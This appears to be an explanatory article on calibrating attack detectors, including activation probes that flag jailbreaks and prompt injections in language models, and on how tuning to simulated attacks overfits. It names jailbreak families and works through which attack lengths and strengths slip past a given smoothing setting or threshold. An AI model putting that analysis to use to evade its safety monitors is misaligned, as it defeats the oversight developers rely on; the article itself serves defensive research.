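# Tuning attack detectors on simulated attacks, and the risk of fitting the defence to those attacks

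## What is set when a detector is calibrated, and why are simulated attacks used?

An attack detector scores each input or event and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Detectors monitor computer networks for intruders and screen files for malware. More recently, developers have used them with large language models to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads for a user) and other misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Everything else is benign traffic, which makes up nearly all of the total.

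The defender sets a threshold, which is how high a detector's score must be to flag an attack, along with a handful of similar values. Tuning, or calibrating, a detector means choosing these values from data. Real attacks are scarce, so the data usually include simulated attacks, which the defender has generated or collected for the purpose.

### From raw scores to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, which gives the token at position t a raw score s_t. A prompt of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 scores, which the detector has to turn into one decision.

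Using the highest raw token score works badly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic on its jailbreak detectors, warn that one token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole harmless exchange. *Before the Last Token* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that probes miss, also found single-token scores too noisy to use this way. Averaging over the whole prompt can miss an attack, because the dangerous passage may be a tiny part of a long text and the harmless remainder lowers the average, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

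Most designs therefore smooth the scores over a short stretch. One way is the sliding-window mean, the average of the last M scores:

m_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−M+1)) / M

The other is the exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous smoothed value:

E_t = a·s_t + (1 − a)·E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0 and a between 0 and 1

The detector then raises an alarm if the largest smoothed value anywhere in the input exceeds the threshold. The smoothing constants M and a set how many successive scores count towards each comparison. The larger a is, the more weight the newest score gets relative to earlier ones.

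Two invented inputs show the effect, with a = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6. The first has one isolated spike, and the second has a lower but sustained rise.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: raw score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spike: smoothed | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sustained: raw score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
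| Sustained: smoothed | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The spike peaks at 0.49 and does not raise an alarm. The sustained input raises an alarm at the fifth token, though its raw scores are all lower than the spike's. With a = 0.9 and the same threshold, both inputs raise an alarm at the third token.

A moving average keeps only one number in memory, while a window keeps the last M scores. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues train their probe with a window of 16 tokens and run it with a moving average. A window of M tokens corresponds roughly to a moving average with a = 2/(M + 1), which gives the scores the same average age. A window of 16 therefore corresponds to a of about 0.12, and a = 0.5 corresponds to a window of only three tokens. Published window lengths vary widely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which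 describes misuse detectors built at Google DeepMind, uses a default of 10 tokens, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses 40.

Some detectors have more values to set. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors a model's activations while the model writes its reply. The detector takes a trimmed mean over 8 tokens in each of 8 layers (successive stages of the model's computation), averages across the layers and applies a moving average to the result. It raises an alarm only after three consecutive steps at or above the threshold. The alarm pauses the reply while a language model judges whether the text is harmful. The designers had to choose the token window, the number of layers, the weight of the moving average, the threshold and the number of consecutive steps. A setting is one complete choice of such values.

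### Learned weights and chosen settings

An optimisation procedure learns a probe's weights from labelled examples, adjusting them until attacks tend to score high and benign inputs low. The setting is separate from the weights and is chosen afterwards, and training may not involve it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, trained their moving-average probe on the plain mean over all tokens and added the smoothing only at evaluation. They kept a = 0.5 because it "performed best in preliminary experiments". That is a sensible way to choose a value, but the choice then depends on whichever attacks those experiments contained.

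When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that they calibrated their classifiers, they mean that they set the thresholds. "Calibration" has another meaning in statistics, where a calibrated forecaster's predictions come true about 80% of the time when she gives them a probability of 80%. A detector's threshold can be well chosen even if its scores are useless as probabilities. For example, if all the final scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring both the scores and the threshold would ruin the scores as probabilities without changing which inputs raise an alarm.

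### Counting errors when attacks are rare

A detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms, so two rates are needed to describe it at a given threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The miss rate, or false-negative rate (FNR), is one minus the TPR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR.

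When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low FPR can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% still leaves about 1,000 false alarms. At 0.01%, about 100 remain, and attacks make up nearly half of the flagged prompts. Raising the TPR to 100% would add only ten true alarms.

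Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. He imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected everyone to ignore the alarms at the higher rate. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, so the exact rate that staff would tolerate is a guess, although the percentages follow from his assumptions. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*,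 complained that the field still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is.

When a detector guards a language model, a false alarm can make the system refuse a legitimate question or run a second, slower check. Developers who have room for the second check can let the first detector flag more.

Many papers report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what one of them will catch. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) report that a jailbreak detector on one model had an AUROC of 0.942 for attacks of a certain type, yet caught 11.4% of them at a threshold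 meant to hold the FPR to 5%. Nearly all of those attacks scored higher than most benign prompts, but few scored higher than 95% of them, which is roughly what the threshold required. To address this problem, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area on a logarithmic scale of FPR, from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the low rates more weight.

### Two ways to choose a threshold

The first way uses only benign traffic. The defender chooses a tolerable FPR, α, runs the detector on a sample of benign inputs, and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores. With 1,000 benign prompts and α = 1%, ten of the scores lie above the threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set most of their thresholds this way, at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rate will hold in deployment only if the benign sample resembles the real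 traffic.

The second way uses attacks as well. The defender tries many thresholds on a mixed set and keeps the one with the smallest weighted sum of errors:

loss = (w₁·FPR + w₂·FNR) / (w₁ + w₂)

Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, because they want almost no false alarms. One percentage point of FPR therefore counts as much as ten points of FNR. A threshold with an FPR of 0.5% and an FNR of 10% has a lower, and so better, weighted sum (0.75) than one with an FPR of 1.5% and an FNR of 2% (0.85), although the second misses far fewer attacks. *Before the Last Token* simply chose the threshold that classified the most training prompts correctly. Its harmful training prompts were direct requests, and it did not use jailbreaks to choose the threshold.

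The quantile rule sets the threshold from benign scores alone, so the threshold itself cannot overfit to attacks. But benign scores cannot show which smoothing constant a catches more attacks, because every value of a has a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on the benign sample. To choose among these pairs of constant and threshold, the defender needs either attacks to test them on or some prior belief about what attacks look like. The same holds for choosing among several trained probes.

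### Why the attacks are simulated

Real attacks would be better material than simulated ones, but defenders mostly don't have them. *PHANTOM* (2025), a paper on generating artificial network attacks, notes that collecting a usable sample of the rarer kinds would take years of monitoring across thousands of networks, and that researchers cannot ethically attack a working network to get one. An attack that does occur may leave as few as two entries in the relevant logs, according to *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017). Victims also have reasons to keep their records private. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of how enterprises detect and respond to intrusions, found that nearly all the systems it covered relied on simulated attacks or on red teams (people whom the defender asks to break in). It identified only one that had used a real instance of an intruder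 moving from machine to machine.

Labelling is a separate difficulty, because events in raw logs are not marked as attacks or benign. *SoK* (2022), a review of unlabelled data in threat detection, observes that even experts find it hard to verify what a given sample is. Labels may also arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) simulated malware detectors that received each label some days after the file, and they performed differently from the same detectors under the usual assumption of instant labels. The attacks in a defender's records are also mostly the ones that somebody noticed. Attacks that the old detector missed would be the most useful for tuning a new one, but they are the least likely to be recorded.

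Simulation removes the labelling problem because the experimenter already knows which events are attacks. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes how network researchers inject known attacks at scheduled times and use the schedule to label the data. For language models, security specialists write some attacks by hand, and other language models write many more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about biological weapons, which they varied by translating them, putting them into cipher or wrapping them in known jailbreak templates. Red-teamers contribute prompts that worked against earlier defences. Researchers also run published attack programs over a list of harmful requests, as Liu and colleagues did with 12 programs and 100 requests.

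Attacks made by the same method form an attack family, and they resemble one another more than they resemble other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested on twelve families. In some, a program optimises a string of characters to break the model's refusal and appends it to the request. One family translates the request into Zulu, another splits it into innocent-looking parts, and in others a second language model rewrites the request until the attack succeeds. In industrial control systems, the families differ in how they unfold over time. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of the data available for such systems, lists spikes, slow drifts, oscillations and switching patterns, and criticises datasets that label them all "attack".

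A simulated set typically contains a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, often as many attacks as benign cases. This does not bias the TPR or the FPR, because each is calculated from one class only, but it makes the share of alarms that are true look much higher than it will be on real traffic. The mix of attacks is a harder problem, because the TPR depends on which attack families the defender included and in what proportions, and nobody knows how often future attackers will use each method. *After the Breach* calls it an open question how well the simulations represent real attacks.

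Overfitting is a concern because the setting that does best on the attacks used for tuning (A) may do less well on other attacks (B). Tuning picks the setting with the highest TPR on A among those that keep the FPR within budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that this setting catches 95% of A and 60% of B. The defender's test on A was then 35 points too optimistic about B, but the choice of setting may explain only part of that gap, because B may be harder to detect. The two effects can be separated by finding the best setting for B under the same FPR limit. If that setting catches 70% of B, tuning on A lowered detection of B by ten points. The other 25 points are due to the detector's scores, and no threshold or smoothing constant would recover them.

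## How do a threshold and a smoothing constant come to fit particular attacks?

Smoothing averages out random noise, but it also flattens the rise in score that an attack produces. The amount of flattening depends on the smoothing constant and on how long the attack lasts. A defender who picks the constant that does best on simulated attacks is therefore, in effect, picking a length of attack to look for.

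### Two constants and two attacks

Suppose that a detector's raw scores on benign text vary around zero with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and that the noise in each score is independent of the rest. An attack adds a fixed amount A to L successive scores. The moving average E_t starts near zero, and the first token of the attack lifts it by aA. Each later token closes a fraction a of the gap that remains between the average and A. After L tokens the attack has lifted the average to

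peak = A·(1 − (1 − a)^L)

To find the noise that survives smoothing, write E_t as a weighted sum of all past scores, in which the score from j tokens ago has the weight a(1 − a)^j. The variances of independent terms add up, each multiplied by its squared weight, and the squared weights sum to a/(2 − a). The smoothed noise therefore has a standard deviation of

σ·√(a/(2 − a))

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university course notes, contains the same derivation. The defender now sets the threshold at three of these standard deviations and tries two smoothing constants on two attacks.

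| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.344 | 0.866 |
| Long weak attack (A = 0.5, L = 20), peak | 0.439 | 0.500 |
| Short strong attack (A = 1.5, L = 2), peak | 0.285 | 1.125 |

The detector catches the long weak attack only with a = 0.1 and the short strong one only with a = 0.5. With a = 0.5 the average follows both attacks more closely, but it also follows the noise, so the threshold has to be two and a half times as high. A defender who had simulated only long weak attacks would choose a = 0.1, measure a detection rate of 100%, and miss every short strong attack after deployment.

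These peaks are calculated without noise during the attack, which exaggerates the contrast. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that the smoothed score is above the threshold on the last token of the long weak attack is about 80% with a = 0.1 and 10% with a = 0.5. For the short strong attack, the chances are 30% and 82%. Noise could also push the score over the threshold on any of the long attack's twenty tokens, so a = 0.5 would catch that attack far more often than 10% of the time.

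In this example, a = 0.18 is a compromise. The threshold is then 0.472 and both attacks peak at 0.491, so the detector just catches each of them, with a last-token chance of only about 55% for either attack. Whether tuning finds this value depends on the mix of simulated attacks, which the defender may have chosen arbitrarily. If we treat the last-token chances as rough detection rates, a set with 70% long attacks favours a = 0.1, which catches 65% of the set against 55% for a = 0.18. A set with 70% short attacks favours a = 0.5, which catches 60%.

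Dividing the peak by the standard deviation of the smoothed noise shows what the constant is adapting to:

peak / noise = (A/σ)·(1 − (1 − a)^L)·√((2 − a)/a)

The strength A only multiplies the whole expression, so the value of a that maximises it depends only on the attack length L. The best value is exactly 0.5 for a two-token attack and about 0.06 for a twenty-token attack. For long attacks, doubling the length roughly halves the best a. With a sliding window, the ratio is highest when the window is exactly as long as the attack. Under this model, the Gemini probes' default window of 10 tokens would suit a dangerous passage of about 10 tokens. Real scores don't rise by a constant amount, and neighbouring tokens are unlikely to have independent noise, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not to the exact value of a constant.

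### Control charts and the size of a shift

Quality engineers met the same problem in factories. A control chart tracks measurements of a process, such as the diameter of piston rings, and signals when they move away from their target. In 1959 Roberts introduced a chart based on the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, worked out how quickly such charts respond. They divided the range between the control limits into narrow intervals and calculated the probability of the average moving from each interval to every other at the next observation. From these probabilities they obtained the average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. To compare constants fairly, they chose limits that gave every chart one false alarm per 500 observations on average. They then shifted the process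 by various amounts, measured in standard deviations of a single observation, and computed the mean delay.

| Size of shift | Best a | Delay at best a | Delay at a = 0.1 | Delay at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 28.7 | 31.3 | 88.8 |
| 1 | 0.12–0.15 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 0.36–0.37 | 3.51 | 4.36 | 3.63 |
| 3 | 0.66–0.70 | 1.86 | 2.87 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.82–0.95 | 1.21 | 2.19 | 1.34 |

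In the worked example, the strength of the attack did not affect the best constant because the attack's length was fixed. A factory fault, however, lasts until somebody repairs it, so a chart can keep gathering evidence until it detects the shift. The best constant then rises with the size of the shift, because a larger shift takes fewer observations to detect and so favours lighter smoothing.

The long weak attack in the example is a shift of one standard deviation, and the short strong attack is a shift of three. In a factory, the wrong smoothing constant delays the alarm, but an attack in a prompt may end before the alarm is raised, so the detector can miss it. With a = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation takes 17.5 observations on average to detect. An attack of that strength would probably raise an alarm more often than not if it lasted twenty tokens, but would usually be missed if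 it lasted five.

The worked example sets both thresholds at three standard deviations, which does not give equal numbers of false alarms, because heavily smoothed scores cross the threshold in fewer, longer runs. As the table shows, Lucas and Saccucci needed 2.81 standard deviations at a = 0.1 and 3.07 at a = 0.5 to equalise the false alarms. With those multiples, the example's thresholds would be 0.323 and 0.887, and each smoothing constant would still catch one attack and miss the other.

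Even among smoothing constants that are close together, the ranking can change with the size of the shift. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compares chart designs, including EWMA charts with constants of 0.152, 0.206 and 0.25. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it reports the best performance at 0.152 and relatively poor performance at 0.25. For a shift of two standard deviations, 0.25 had the shortest delays.

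The main alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, does not escape the choice. Page introduced it in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the observations exceed a reference value k, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and signals when the total passes a limit h:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the observation's distance from the target in standard deviations. For downward shifts, *Formulas for Cumulative Sums* reverses the sign of z_t. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. For normal noise, an observation above that midpoint between the target and the shifted mean is more likely under the shifted mean, so it should add to the total. Bourazas notes in lecture slides that the CUSUM chart's optimality properties hold for a shift of a given size. Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between a CUSUM with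 k = 0.5 and EWMA charts designed for a shift of one standard deviation.

Even with better mathematics, a defender still has to guess the shift. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) derives formulas for optimising the smoothing constant together with the average's starting value, assuming independent observations and full knowledge of their distribution before and after the change. A defender can estimate the distribution before the change from benign traffic, but simulated attacks provide only a guess at the distribution after it.

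Lucas and Saccucci recommend a procedure for choosing the smoothing constant. The engineer specifies a tolerable frequency of false alarms and a shift to detect quickly, looks up the best constant for those requirements, and then examines the delays for all the other shifts before accepting it. A defender who reports only the detection rate on the simulated attacks has skipped the last step of this procedure. Lucas and Saccucci disagree with Hunter's earlier proposal to choose the constant that best forecasts the next observation in past data, arguing that past data are a guide but the chart must guard against future shifts. Running several smoothing constants at once can cover more than one kind of shift.

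### The share of attacks in the tuning set

A threshold chosen to minimise errors on a mix of benign inputs and simulated attacks depends on how strong those attacks are, whereas one set at a quantile of benign scores does not. Suppose every simulated attack scores at least 5, while a few benign inputs score as high as 4.5. Raising the threshold to just below 5 removes the last false alarms without missing any simulated attacks, so tuning will put it there. A real attack that scores 4 then gets through, although a threshold of 3.9 would have caught it and every simulated attack.

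The proportion of attacks can move the threshold too, even if the attacks themselves stay the same. This happens when the defender maximises the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's performance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (another name for the detection rate). With r benign cases for every attack, it works out as

F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + r·FPR)

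As r increases, a given FPR lowers F1 more, and the best threshold rises. To see by how much, suppose benign and attack scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign scores and 3 for attack scores.

| Attacks in the tuning set | Threshold with highest F1 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 94% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 81% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2.8 | 59% | 0.28% |
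| 0.1% | 3.4 | 36% | 0.04% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a service with 1,000,000 prompts and 100 attacks, the threshold from the evenly split set would catch 94 attacks and raise about 72,000 false alarms. The threshold from the set with 0.1% attacks would catch 36 and raise about 400. Neither is wrong in itself, but the defender should choose between them based on how many false alarms the service can handle, not on a convenient ratio of simulated attacks to benign cases. A weighted sum of FPR and FNR does not depend on that ratio.

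Hossain and Aljoby (2026) tuned a detector this way in *LEAD-Drift*. Their system predicts network service failures rather than attacks, but its alarm works like those of attack detectors. A small neural network gives each minute a risk score, a moving average with a = 1/3 smooths the scores, and the system raises an alarm when the average reaches a threshold. Their stated aim was the earliest possible warning within a limit on false alarms. Because such a limit may not be available in practice, they instead chose the threshold with the highest F1.

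The data came from a simulator that injected about one failure per simulated day. A minute counted as positive if a failure followed within a set horizon. With a 60-minute horizon, one of three tested, about 4% of minutes were positive. If a real service failed once a month, about 0.14% would be positive, and the threshold would need to be higher for the same scores.

In cross-validation the detector caught every failure, on average 53.6 minutes ahead, and raised 0.81 false alarms a day. That is less than one false alarm per failure in the simulator, but it would be about 24 per failure if failures happened once a month. The simulated failures were all of one type, in which processor use slowly climbed while memory use fell. Splitting the data into folds kept the test minutes out of tuning, but the same generator produced both the tuning and the test data. Hossain and Aljoby caution that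 the results describe controlled conditions and that the simulator cannot fully capture unseen kinds of failure.

### Marks left by the simulator

Simulated attacks may share features unrelated to attacking. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, describe a case from their own benchmark, which tests language-model agents that call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting them. In each simulated attack, a tool server returns honest results for the first few calls and then begins to withhold or falsify them. The accompanying detector, SHIELD, compares later responses with the honest early ones.

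The benchmark's code simulated an unresponsive server by emitting an internal error marker. A detector could have caught every one of these attacks by searching for that marker. Real outages produce only a generic error message, so a high detection rate on the benchmark would not have shown how well the detector would work in deployment. Rostamzadeh and colleagues therefore excluded the marker from the features SHIELD could use. SHIELD instead checks whether failures persist across calls and whether they affect only some calls.

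They could do this because they had written the simulator and knew about the marker. Other traces are harder to notice. For example, if one language model writes all the simulated attacks and people write the benign prompts, a probe may partly learn to tell the two styles apart. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also disclose that their knowledge of the attack types helped them choose the suspicious field names listed in SHIELD's first stage. This dependence is milder, since real attackers might use those fields too, and most of SHIELD's detections came from a later stage that did not use the list.

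An artefact in the simulated attacks can distort the threshold and smoothing constant as well as the learned weights. Suppose each simulated attack begins with a telltale two-token phrase, followed by a long passage that raises the score only slightly. The phrase produces a short spike, so tuning favours a = 0.5 over a = 0.1 and a threshold above benign noise but below the spike. Real attacks without the phrase produce only the slight rise, which the detector was not tuned to catch. Tuning again after removing the phrase from the simulated attacks, or adding it to benign cases, would reveal the problem, but someone must first suspect the phrase.

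### The length of the input

A detector that raises an alarm on the largest smoothed score anywhere in an input has more chances of a false alarm in a longer input. If each of n independent steps has a probability p of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 100,000 per step, the detector flags 1% of benign inputs of 1,000 steps and 63% of benign inputs of 100,000 steps. These figures assume that steps are independent, which they are not, because successive values of a moving average share most of their past scores. But Lucas and Saccucci found that, except for very short runs, the time until a false alarm is distributed nearly as it would be if steps were independent. The formula therefore remains approximately correct if 1/p is the average number of steps between false alarms, here 100,000.

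So a threshold tuned on short benign prompts can flag far too many long documents, even if their text is equally harmless throughout. The same arithmetic inflates the detection rate when the simulated attacks are longer than the benign inputs. A detector whose scores were pure noise, with a threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs of 1,000 steps, would flag 63% of attacks of 100,000 steps. A defender comparing settings on that data would partly be selecting for sensitivity to length. Comparing attacks with benign inputs of similar length removes this effect.

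Raising the threshold to suit long inputs makes short attacks harder to detect. With normally distributed noise, the threshold must rise from about 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations to keep the FPR at 1% as the input grows from 1,000 to 100,000 independent steps. It must rise further if real scores produce extreme values more often than normally distributed noise does. A short attack's peak score does not increase with the length of the document around it, so an attack that peaks at 4.8 standard deviations raises an alarm at the threshold for short inputs but not at the threshold for long ones.

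## Why does a larger sample of the same attacks not solve the problem?

More data usually reduces overfitting. A setting tuned on 10,000 simulated attacks fits the quirks of individual attacks less closely than one tuned on 100, and a standard formula gives an upper bound on the remaining error. But the formula assumes that the simulated attacks are independent of each other and that future attacks come from the same distribution, and either assumption may not hold for attacks on a detector.

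### The guarantee for independent attacks

Suppose a defender compares K settings on n attacks. Each setting has an observed detection rate on those n attacks and a true rate, which is its average over the whole distribution they came from. For a single setting fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two rates differ by τ or more to 2·exp(−2τ²n). The probability that this happens to at least one of K settings is at most K times as large, which statisticians call the union bound. Setting that total equal to a small probability d and solving for τ gives

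τ = √(ln(2K/d) / (2n))

With 1,000 settings, 10,000 attacks and d = 0.05, τ is 0.023. So there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 observed rates are within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones, including the rate for the setting the defender picks. The number of settings has little effect on τ because it is inside a logarithm. A million settings would raise τ only to 0.030.

Experiments on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are just as reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the harm from tuning on test data, which textbooks forbid. In each run they tried 30 configurations, then compared the one that scored best on the test data with the one that scored best on separate validation data. Tuning on the test data inflated the scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model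 and benchmark in their main results, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, both procedures picked the same configuration in more than 40% of runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

These validation and test sets were random splits of one pool of examples, so they met the formula's assumption about the distribution. Fregonara and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Recht and others, who built new test sets for two image benchmarks by imitating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on one benchmark and 11–14% on the other, largely because the new images differed from the old ones and not because researchers had overfitted to the old test set. If accuracy can fall that much on a careful imitation, a detector's accuracy could fall further against an attacker who is trying to be different.

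### Ten thousand attacks from ten families

Suppose the 10,000 attacks come from ten families of 1,000 each. A detector that catches one member of a family will often catch most of the others. In the extreme case, where a detector catches either all of a family or none of it, the sample contains only ten independent results. With n = 10, the formula gives a τ of 73 percentage points, so an observed detection rate of 80% would be compatible with any true rate from 7% to 100%.

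Most families are less uniform than that. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how uniform they are. Here it is the correlation between two attacks of the same family in whether they raise an alarm. The variance of an average depends on the covariance between every pair of results, and each attack has m − 1 relatives in a family of size m. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance of the observed detection rate by the design effect:

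DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

The effective sample size is the number of attacks divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent attacks that would give the same information. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is about 301, so 10,000 attacks give as much information as about 33 independent ones. If the true detection rate is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 independent attacks.

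| Families | Attacks per family | Total attacks | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ, however many attacks the defender generates per family. A language model can easily write another 990,000 variations on ten methods, but they would barely increase the effective sample size.

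The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2 in practice, though the range is very wide. At ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 attacks would give as much information as 99 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering in tests of language models. One test poses each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, and its standard error was 1.88 times what the usual formula for independent questions gives. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The same calculation gives roughly 0.5 and 0.1 for two reading tests with several questions per passage. None of these figures come from attacks, but defenders can check how much detection rates vary between families in their own data. If the average rate is 80%, a ρ of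 0.3 means that the families' rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points.

Evaluators of language models have begun to apply such corrections to attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting the design effect for families of red-team prompts, and warns that using the effective sample size in a formula for independent trials gives only an approximation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks according to the share of building blocks they have in common. If all jailbreaks have equal weight, and the overlap between two jailbreaks is ρ within a family and zero across families, its formula reduces to n divided by the design effect. This method needs no test results, but it treats two jailbreaks with no shared building blocks as independent even if both exploit the same weakness in a detector.

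### Picking the highest score

Small effective samples also make the winning setting look better than it is. Suppose 50 settings all have a true detection rate of 80%, and their observed rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what 64 independent attacks would give. The highest of 50 such errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so the best observed rate will be about

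0.80 + 2.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.91

The defender would report a detection rate of 91% for a setting that catches 80% of attacks. Each setting's observed rate is right on average, but a defender who picks the highest tends to pick a setting whose rate came out too high by chance. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, according to *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023).

Eleven points is a pessimistic figure for 50 settings of one detector. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) lists four things that determine the bias: the number of configurations, the correlation between their results, the sample size, and how far the best configuration is ahead of the rest. Settings that share a probe and a test set tend to err together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best observed rate would be about 84%. If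 one setting were truly far better than the others, it would win without luck, and the bias would be close to zero. With 10,000 independent attacks, the errors would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the bias would be less than one point even for 50 equally good settings with independent errors. But if the 10,000 attacks came from the ten families above, the standard deviation would be 7 points again.

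The simplest remedy is to test the chosen setting once on attacks that were not used to choose it. When data are scarce, developers can use a similar method called nested cross-validation. They split the data into parts, choose a setting using all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) credits Cawley and Talbot (2010) with showing why separating the data used for choosing from the data used for testing is essential for an unbiased estimate.

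Neither remedy accounts for families if the defender splits the attacks at random, because members of every family end up on both sides of the split. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) found that nested cross-validation removed the bias from choosing the best configuration but still gave over-optimistic estimates on clustered data. To avoid this, the defender has to keep whole families out of tuning.

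### How test attacks become tuning data

A test set stops being fresh once the defender uses its results to change the detector. Suppose a detector misses most of the test attacks written in cipher, so the defender adds a feature that recognises ciphers and runs the test again. The new score is partly a score on tuning data, even though no test attack entered the training set.

This kind of reuse is harmless if the defender only chooses from a list of settings fixed in advance, because the union bound already covers every setting on the list, in whatever order the defender tries them. Changes outside the list, such as new features or a retrained probe, are harder to account for. When each change depends on the last result, the bound has to cover every detector the defender might have built had the results been different.

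In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger with pure noise. They generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and assigned labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst split the data into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 independent cases each, then kept the columns that correlated noticeably with the label, in the same direction, in both sets. A majority vote of the 500 kept columns with the strongest training correlations scored over 63% on the holdout set, even though that set was large and the analyst had used it only to double-check individual columns.

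Their remedy, the reusable holdout, is an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the quantity on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a tolerance, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
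3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

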